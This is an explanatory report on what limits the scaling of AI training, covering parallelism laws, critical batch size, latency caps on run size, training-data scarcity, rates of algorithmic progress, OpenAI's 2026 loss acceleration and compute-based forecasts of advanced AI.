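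In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that the sequential part of a job limits how much extra processors can speed it up. Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are steps that must happen one after another. Any number of processors can share the other 95 hours of work. If s is the sequential fraction and N the number of processors, Amdahl's law is

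speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

| Processors | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 200 | 5.48 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.10 | 19.6 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 20 |

Going from 100 processors to 200 doubles the cost of the hardware and saves less than half an hour.

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get a bigger computer rarely use it to finish the same job sooner. They run a bigger job in the same time. If the sequential part still takes 5 hours, 100 processors can spend the other 95 hours on 9,500 hours' worth of shared work. One processor would need 9,505 hours for that job, so the speed-up is 95. Gustafson's law is

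speed-up = s + (1 − s)N

where s is now the sequential share of the time on the large machine. Under this rule the speed-up keeps growing almost in proportion to the number of processors.

AI developers mostly behave as Gustafson described, using extra chips to train larger models. But his law assumes that the sequential part of a job stays the same size as the job grows, and in AI training the sequential part grows too.

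### Why training has to happen in order

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, and it arranges them in layers. Training repeats the same cycle many times:

1. The chips pass a batch of text through the layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so it has to wait for that output.
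2. They compare the model's predictions with the real text to measure the error.
3. They work back from the last layer to the first, calculating how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Here each layer has to wait for the one after it.
4. They combine the suggested changes from the whole batch and update the parameters.

The next batch can't start until the update is finished, because it uses the new parameters.

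Within a cycle, chips can share a lot of the work. They can each process different texts from the batch or do part of one layer's arithmetic. They can also hold different layers and pass small pieces of the batch from one chip to the next, like cars on an assembly line. These methods all require chips to exchange results, which takes time.

### How big can a batch be?

The simplest way to keep more chips busy is to use a bigger batch, which means processing more texts before each update to the parameters. Each text gives only a rough indication of how the parameters should change, and averaging over more texts gives a more accurate one. While batches are small, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed. Past a point called the critical batch size, the average is accurate enough that more text adds little. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) showed that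 the amount of noise in the suggested changes roughly predicts this size, which ranged from 20 examples to over 10 million across tasks.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that two simple formulas fit the trade-off fairly well:

data needed = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

updates needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

Here B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size, D_min is the least data needed to reach a given error, and S_min is the fewest updates needed to reach it.

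| Batch size | Data and compute, relative to the minimum | Updates, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 11 | 1.1 |

A developer who goes from the critical size to ten times that size uses 5.5 times as much computation and still needs 55 per cent as much time.

The critical batch size grows as models train on more data. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grew roughly as the amount of data to the power of 0.47, but hardly depended on model size. Bergsma and colleagues got nearly the same result with a different set-up. So with four times as much data, batches can be about twice as large, and the run needs about twice as many updates.

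The critical batch size also changes during a run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. They trained a billion-parameter model to a slightly lower error than the original run, with 43 per cent fewer updates.

These results show how far Gustafson's reply applies to AI. By a common rule of thumb, a model makes the best use of compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, so parameters and data both grow as the square root of compute. A run with 10,000 times as much compute would use 100 times as much data and need about 10 times as many updates. If the number of layers grows as it has in past models, the larger model would have about 3.5 times as many layers, so the run would have about 35 times as many operations in sequence. That is far less than the 10,000-fold increase in compute,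 so most of the extra work can happen in parallel, but the sequential part keeps growing.

### How delays cap the size of a run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a run can get before these delays fill all the time available. They estimated that one multiplication within a layer takes at least 9 microseconds (millionths of a second), however many chips share it, because the chips need time to start the calculation and exchange results. Their cap for a three-month run works out like this:

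1. Each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, which take 36 microseconds.
2. A model with 100 layers therefore needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per batch, so three months is enough for about 2.2 billion batches.
3. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model sees 8.8 quadrillion tokens (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion).
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 440 trillion parameters.
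5. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which comes to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

On these assumptions, nobody could finish a larger run in three months, however many chips they used. Epoch AI's 2024 study of growth to 2030 put the cap between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

| Assumption | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 3 months | 9 months |
| Batch size | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens, rising with model size |
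| Layers | 100 | rising with model size, to several hundred |
| Shortest delay per layer | 36 microseconds | 290–440 microseconds |
| Cap in FLOP | 2 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The estimates agree mostly because their differences cancel out. Epoch AI assumes a longer run and larger batches, which raise the cap, but also longer delays and extra layers, which lower it. The estimates aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI used Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's measurement of how long a chip takes to start a multiplication. Both are also very sensitive to their inputs. If delays were ten times shorter, a run could process ten times as many tokens and train a model ten times as large, so the cap would rise a hundredfold.

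Adding chips brings smaller gains long before the cap. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that H100s in the usual servers of eight would lose efficiency in three-month runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because they would spend too much time waiting for data. That is 40 times the computation used to train Grok 4, the largest known run in mid-2026, but a tenth of the run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. Beyond this point, doubling the number of chips would give only about 1.6 to 1.7 times as much useful computation, and at the cap it would give no increase.

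### What could move the cap?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated several improvements. The table shows how large a three-month run could get before its chips' efficiency fell below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain.

| Change to an H100 cluster | Largest efficient run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 10²⁹ |
| All chips linked as fast as those within one server | 4 × 10²⁹ |
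| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Same hardware, but useful batch size grows much faster with compute | 3 × 10³³ |

Engineers are working on faster links. Nvidia's NVL72 system joins 72 chips in one rack, and *A Tabular Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training* (2026) notes that the links in such systems have far more capacity than the usual links between servers. Software can also hide delays by sending data while the chips calculate. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that this and related techniques cut one demanding kind of communication to less than 10 per cent of training time. Models could also use fewer layers. Researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from finished models with little loss of quality, though it isn't clear that developers could leave those layers out from the start.

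Batch size could matter most, and the evidence on it has improved since 2024. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate assumed that the critical batch size grows as the 1/6 power of compute. Their optimistic case used a power of about 1/3, a figure from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The later finding that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of data implies a power of about 1/4.

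By a rough calculation from their formulas, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens has only about an hour of unavoidable delay. If the delay grows 35-fold each time runs become 10,000 times larger, it reaches three months at about 2 × 10³³ FLOP. That would raise the cap a hundredfold, but this estimate assumes the pattern holds for runs at least a trillion times larger than the experiments behind it.

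Developers will probably run out of money before they reach any of these caps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### What does ten times the compute buy?

Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more parameters, data and compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains the usual formula as a sum of three parts: what nobody could predict, what the model was too small to learn, and what it had too little data to learn. In symbols,

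error = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is now the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs. More compute can reduce the last two parts but not E.

According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, the reducible part of the error falls as roughly the 1/6 power of compute if a developer divides that compute sensibly between a larger model and more data.

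| Compute multiplied by | Reducible error left |
|---|---|
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 32% |
| 4,096 | 25% |

Each halving of the reducible error takes 64 times as much compute as the last. With the same chips and methods, a developer that had spent $1 billion on a run would need $64 billion to halve the reducible error and about $4 trillion to halve it again. If its budget stayed constant and performance per dollar kept growing 1.49-fold a year, the first halving would take about ten years. These figures depend heavily on the exponent. The values that Bergsma and colleagues fitted imply an exponent of about 0.15 instead of 0.167, which raises the compute multiple for each halving from 64 to about 107. Better methods can lower the reducible error at any given amount of compute, so these figures apply only while methods stay the same.

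Prediction error is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. In an early illustration from CSET, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programming problems that a model's code solved from about 65 to about 75 per cent. CSET projected that $1 billion would raise the share to only about 80 per cent, and that $1 trillion, a thousand times as much, would raise it to about 90 per cent, halving the failure rate.

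Record pass rates had already exceeded these figures by the time CSET published them, because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models. CSET took this as a sign that ingenuity can achieve more than large-scale investment. It also argued that small gains can justify their cost if they make a valuable ability possible. For example, raising an AI agent's success rate on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises its chance of finishing a 100-step task from 37 to 90 per cent.

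Later methods made results depend even less on training spending. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering and using more compute on each answer. CSET's projection had counted only the cost of training a bigger model with earlier methods.

### How much training data is left?

The scaling law holds only if data grows along with the model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used to train models on text grows fourfold a year, while text on the web grows by 3 per cent. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens.

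Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of the web is good enough to use, how many times a model can learn from the same text, or how many tokens an image should count as. Epoch AI reached the high end by starting with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and counting images and video as another 4 quadrillion. It assumed that this total would double by 2030, that developers would discard 80 per cent of it as low quality, and that models would be trained on the rest ten times.

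Some models need more data than this rule suggests. A sparse model saves compute by using only some of its parameters for each token. But *Slowdown After 2028* cites evidence that a model using a thirty-second of its parameters at a time needs about six times as many tokens for each parameter in use. On that basis, it calculates that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 would need 400 trillion tokens, about ten times what the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout said they had used. It forecasts that natural text will run out around 2028 or 2029. The largest known run in mid-2026 used only an eighth of the compute in that calculation, so the shortage may arrive later than forecast.

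Developers can stretch their data by repeating it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, while gains became small after about 16 passes and stopped at 40. A common formula for this is

effective data = U × (1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

where U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how fast repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text and 40 passes are worth 15 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

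Kim and colleagues tested how much unlimited compute could improve small models trained on only 200 million tokens of text. With the usual methods, adding parameters or repeating the text eventually made predictions worse because the models memorised it. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several models helped further. They estimate that the usual methods would need about five times as much data to do as well. Even with these changes, the error approached a minimum that more compute could not reduce.

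A shortage of data can also bring back the problem of sequential steps. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that models learn best from repeated text when batches are small, probably because the extra noise makes memorising harder. In one test, given enough time, 16 chips using small batches produced a better model than 64 chips using large ones.

Min then extrapolated to a model of 70 billion parameters with 10 trillion unique tokens. The best result would take about 214 passes through the data and 340 million updates, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. Eight times as many chips would cut this to about six years, but adding more would not shorten it further. Training would use only about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice the training compute of Grok 4. Min calls the example illustrative, since the largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, and a developer in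 a hurry could accept a slightly worse model and use larger batches.

### Can developers make their own data?

A developer with plenty of chips can use existing models to write new training data, known as synthetic data. This works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a model can write many versions of a program, and the developer can keep the ones that pass a test. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that making enough good synthetic data for a training run might take about as much compute as the run itself. If so, a developer could overcome the data limit by paying for roughly twice as much compute. Epoch AI called this speculative, because nobody had shown it to work at that scale and models trained heavily on other models' output can get worse. It left synthetic data out of its range for 2030.

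Reinforcement learning goes further by removing the need for human-written answers. The model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The developer still needs problems and a reliable way to score the attempts.

In 2025 *Slowdown After 2028* expressed doubt that reinforcement learning could replace ordinary training on text. It cited a study in which models trained with reinforcement learning beat the original models when both had only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do.

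The acceleration Epoch AI found is evidence that the new methods have so far more than made up for scarce text. It can't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because developers began using more compute for each answer at about the same time. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. That measure was based on a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

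These methods make text less of a limit in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. In fields where only an expert or a slow experiment can judge an answer, developers still depend on people to supply the data or the scores. Reinforcement learning also has sequential steps. A model writes tokens one at a time, so a single attempt at a long task can take hours. More chips allow more attempts at once, but the model can't learn from an attempt until it ends.

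## Can better algorithms replace better hardware?

A developer that gains little from extra chips can try to improve its algorithms, the step-by-step methods its chips carry out. A better algorithm reaches the same result with fewer operations. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers pick a result, such as a sorted list or a given prediction error, and compare how much compute was needed to reach it at different dates. If a result took 9 × 10²² FLOP in 2022 and 10²² FLOP in 2024, algorithms became nine times as efficient in two years, or three times each year.

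The usual estimates suggest that better algorithms make language models about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a constant budget would buy three times as much effective compute each year even if chips stopped getting cheaper. The history of other software gives little reason to assume that the pace will continue.

### How often do algorithms improve?

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, 2021) traces the history of 113 families of algorithms, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. A family contains all the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all. In 14 per cent, better methods had transformed what people could use the algorithms for.

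Algorithms improved faster than hardware in 18 per cent of algorithm families for problems with a thousand items, 30 per cent for a million and 43 per cent for a billion. A faster chip gives the same speed-up at every size, but the speed-up from a better algorithm can grow with the problem. For example, a program looking for duplicates in a list of n items takes about n² steps if it compares every item with every other, but about n log₂ n if it sorts the list first and then checks neighbours. The second method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 33 million times as fast for a billion.

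A jump like this happens only once, and there may be nothing similar left to find.

### Proven limits and conjectured ones

Research cannot reduce the number of comparisons needed to sort a list by comparing its items below a fixed minimum. A list of n items can be in n! different orders (n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Comparing two items has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the orders still possible. Any such method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons for some lists. For a billion items, that is about 28.5 billion. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than about 28.9 billion, so no later method of this kind could reduce the worst-case number of comparisons by as much as 2 per cent.

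Even this proof covers only methods that sort by comparing items. Radix sort instead puts numbers into piles according to their digits, and it can be faster.

Strong proofs of this kind are scarce. For most problems, computer scientists have only a conjecture that no much faster method exists, based on decades of failing to find one. Two of the best-known conjectures concerned these problems:

- 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps for n numbers.
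- All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points.

According to the conjectures, no algorithm could lower either exponent, even slightly. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both conjectures in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They worked from a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced, as Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the paper. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

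The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For 3SUM, the number of steps falls by a factor of n²/n^1.9992, or n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that factor is 1.017, which means 1.6 per cent fewer steps.

| Problem | Old exponent | New exponent | Steps saved, n = 1 million | Steps saved, n = 1 billion | n needed to halve the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.1% | 1.6% | about 10³⁷⁶ |
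| All-pairs shortest paths | 3 | 2.9995 | 0.7% | 1.0% | about 10⁶⁰² |

These savings are calculated without counting the extra work in each step of a more complicated method, and that work would probably cancel them on any real computer. The method would halve the work only on a list with far more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Later research may lower the exponents much further, as it did for matrix multiplication, but so far breaking this famous barrier has brought almost no practical gain.

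The result mainly changes what researchers believe is possible. Computer scientists had used the two conjectures to argue that many other problems were hard. For example, they had shown that a fast enough test for whether one polygon fits inside another would make it possible to solve 3SUM in less than n² time. That is no longer a reason to think such a test is impossible, although the result doesn't provide a faster one. A conjectured limit is therefore a much weaker reason than a proven one to expect that research money would be wasted.

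### Do worst cases limit AI?

Most of these limits apply to algorithms that must give an exactly correct answer even on the hardest possible input. AI developers often don't need exact answers or good performance on the hardest inputs, but the limits may still affect useful AI.

There is good evidence that algorithms can find good enough solutions to problems even when finding the best one is too hard. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and most computer scientists think none exists. Yet the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 1.9 million towns and cities that is provably within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. Training AI models is a more relevant example. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that deciding whether a network of three artificial neurons can fit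 a set of examples perfectly is as hard, in the worst case, as the round-trip problem. Developers can still train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters because they need a low error, not the lowest possible one.

The argument fails where a near miss is useless or somebody chooses hard cases on purpose. Both are true of cryptography, since its designers pick hard cases and a key with one wrong digit decrypts nothing. For some problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other, even a rough answer is as hard to guarantee as an exact one. An AI system asked to solve such problems exactly would face the same limits as any other program, however much its developer had spent on it.

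Language models also have a limit of their own, the unpredictable part of the scaling law, and nobody knows how low that floor is.

### How fast have language models improved?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training data could contribute more to performance in later years. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14), which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives Epoch AI's figure as about three times a year.

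These gains come from better training data as well as better model designs. Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new text. They couldn't compare prediction errors across different text collections, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. For models this small, a developer might have gained more by paying people to find and filter text than to redesign the model.

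Some progress needs very little equipment. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examined the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that time, training became 31 times as fast. Some of the speedup came from using the chips more fully, which saves time but not FLOP. Contestants could also tune their methods to this one task.

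| Estimate | What stays fixed | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | prediction error on two text collections | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Patel and Han, data and recipes multiplied together | test score, with runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times |
| NanoGPT speedrun | prediction error and hardware | 2024–2026 | 6.5 times |

### Gains that appear only in large runs

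Patel and Han's runs used about a fifty-millionth of the compute behind Grok 4, and a method can be far more useful at one scale than at another. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A sparse model might save about 10 per cent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but be four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates of algorithmic progress would therefore differ greatly between the two runs.

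Earlier estimates implied that AI algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and measured the loss of efficiency. These improvements explained less than a 10-fold gain, and adding improvements from other studies still left the total under 100-fold. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, which process many tokens at once. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Algorithms therefore became tens of thousands of times as efficient for the largest models, but for small models they improved at a rate closer to that of hardware.

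For the 2024 estimate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which newer methods changed how quickly error falls with scale, but they found almost no effect and left it out of their main results. The later evidence is more convincing because Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs side by side at several sizes. In published results, newer models also tend to be bigger, so it is hard to distinguish statistically between a method that helps at every size and one that helps only large models.

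The figure of three times a year is therefore a risky guide to how far algorithms could make up for missing hardware, because it comes from a period when the industry's training runs were growing several-fold a year.

### The sudden improvement of 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, records how well the company's models predict text before reinforcement learning and other later training. It uses a measure called log-perplexity, or loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text, then averaging the results. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40 per cent.

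Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record, excluding a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, loss falls more and more slowly when effective compute grows steadily, so a speed-up of this size is surprising.

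The record cannot show how much of the speed-up came from algorithms. As Raschka notes, OpenAI's chart gives dates but not training compute. A rough calculation shows how large the combined gain must have been. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the model that began producing major results in mathematics for OpenAI had about 0.76. If the reducible part of the loss falls as the 1/6 power of compute, then with unchanged methods the second model would have needed this many times as much compute as the first:

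((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))⁶

E is the unknown floor. OpenAI expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so the floor is presumably lower than that.

| Assumed floor | Compute needed with unchanged methods |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times as much |
| 0.5 | 15 times as much |
| 0.6 | 53 times as much |

The 1/6 power comes from experiments on other text, so these figures are rough. They still show that even if OpenAI disclosed its compute, the share due to algorithms would depend heavily on a number nobody knows.

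OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to AI systems doing the research. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), gives a more specific version of this explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, and it had spare compute for larger runs. On this account, the seven-fold figure compares a period of slow progress with the catching up that followed. Averaged over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 0.04 a year, which is probably a better guide to the progress that sustained spending produces.

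The measurement may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI tested its models on a fairly small sample of its own code, so a model trained on more code could improve more on this test than on ordinary text. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports another concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart hides some early progress and makes the later fall look steeper. The low recent values seem real, though, because Microsoft measured a loss of 0.819 for one of its own models on the same test with the same tokenizer.

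gw's account fits what OpenAI has disclosed, and it does not require a lasting change in the pace of research. Future models should help to settle the matter. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone.

### Progress that loss does not measure

Models can also improve a great deal while their loss stays the same. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar curve for the company and pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on an AI capabilities index that Anthropic uses.

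| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that progress on loss alone had recently been somewhat slower than threefold a year because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and better data. OpenAI's models fit that guess, since loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

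Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this hidden progress for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, estimates based on loss miss a large part of what research has achieved. Not all of this is algorithmic progress, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use compute.

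IT之家 also reports Kaplan as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Grok 4 took more than five times that amount. The largest Claude models may be exceptions, and smaller models often learn from the output of larger ones, so the total compute needed to produce them may be higher. Even so, Anthropic could evidently sell competitive models without using a record amount of compute for every training run.

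### Does research on algorithms need more chips?

All of this progress happened while developers' supply of chips was growing quickly. If compute stopped growing, money could still pay for more researchers, but they might find fewer improvements.

Researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute on research and experiments rather than on the final training runs of released models. Small experiments can also mislead. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a researcher who tried the sparse model only at 10²⁰ FLOP would see a gain of about 10 per cent and might well drop the idea. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute would slow both the discovery of better methods and their use.

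*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows the logic with two simple formulas. Let C be an AI model's capability, T the compute used to train it and A the quality of the algorithms. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

An extreme version of the dependence on scale is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose A and T are both 10, so C is 100 under either formula. Researchers then make the algorithms 100 times as good, raising A to 1,000. Under the first formula C rises to 10,000 at once. Under the second it stays at 100, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the new algorithms. If T later rises to 100, C jumps to 10,000. OpenAI's history since 2023 looks a little like the second formula if gw is right, since two years of research showed up in the loss only when larger runs succeeded.

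The same paper also offers the counterargument that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they knew larger runs were coming. If compute had stayed constant, they might have looked for methods that worked well at the existing size. If so, the past pattern would be weak evidence of what research could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

The NanoGPT contest gives this reply some support. Contestants made training 31 times as fast without adding hardware, and at least one of their methods also worked on a much larger model. Muon, a new way of calculating how much to change each parameter, became known through the contest, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. But contestants could also draw on ideas from laboratories with far more compute, and most methods that work on small models don't transfer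 as well to large ones.

Davidson adds that the dependence on scale matters less if companies measure progress often. In his example, the sparse model's advantage grows from 1.1 to 4 as runs become 100,000 times larger, about 29 per cent for each tenfold increase. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they grow about 1.65-fold in four months, which would raise the advantage by only about 6 per cent. Nearly all of the gain a company measured over those four months would therefore have been available without any growth in compute. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check. His argument also covers only the use of new methods, and researchers may still need large experiments to discover them.

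The best test would be a period in which compute stopped growing while research continued, but none has occurred since modern AI took off around 2012. Companies hold some relevant evidence. METR examined possible bottlenecks in Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, but Anthropic redacted that analysis, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

If the supply of chips levelled off, algorithms would probably keep improving, but more slowly. If half of the present gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, depends on growing compute, then freezing compute would slow algorithmic progress from a factor of three a year to about 1.7. That would still be faster than the yearly improvement in chips' performance per dollar. The figure of one half is an assumption, and nobody yet has the evidence to measure it.

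## How do AI forecasts combine money with the other limits?

To predict when an AI advance will arrive, forecasters have to account for budgets, chips and algorithms together. Most multiply the three to get effective compute, then estimate when it will reach the amount the advance requires. They disagree about how long spending can keep growing, and about what happens to chips and algorithms when that growth stops.

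*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, assumes that training an AI to do every task in the economy would take about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP with 2025 algorithms, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The table gives the approximate year in which a training run would reach each of these figures, starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025.

| Effective compute required | All trends continue | Budgets freeze | Budgets freeze and algorithms slow |
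|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2031 | 2035 | 2042 |
| 3 × 10³⁶ | 2034 | 2041 | 2051 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2038 | 2048 | 2063 |

If all trends continue, training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If budgets freeze, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, because each dollar buys more compute every year. In the last column, algorithmic progress also slows to 1.7-fold a year, as it would if half of it depended on growing compute. For the middle requirement, a budget freeze in 2025 would have delayed the forecast date by 7 years by itself and by 17 years with slower algorithms. The requirement is a guess with a range of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and it affects the dates about as much as money does.

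### Spending in four models

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a machine to match the human brain. By one estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 30 years of life. Cotra then forecast spending, hardware prices and algorithms as separate trends, and the median date was 2050. Because the trends are separate, a slowdown in spending does not change the other two, as in the "budgets freeze" column.

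Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model links money to the other limits. In it, research spending improves chips and algorithms, and AI gradually takes over research tasks, so less money eventually slows progress in chips, algorithms and AI. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), newer data on compute and algorithms bring the date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

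*GATE* calculates spending within the model. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output among consumption, ordinary investment, computing equipment and research to give people the most valuable consumption over time. If investment in AI brings good returns, the planner invests more, and spending slows only when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Real investors are less far-sighted and cannot capture all the benefits of research, so Epoch AI included optional settings for uncertainty and underinvestment.

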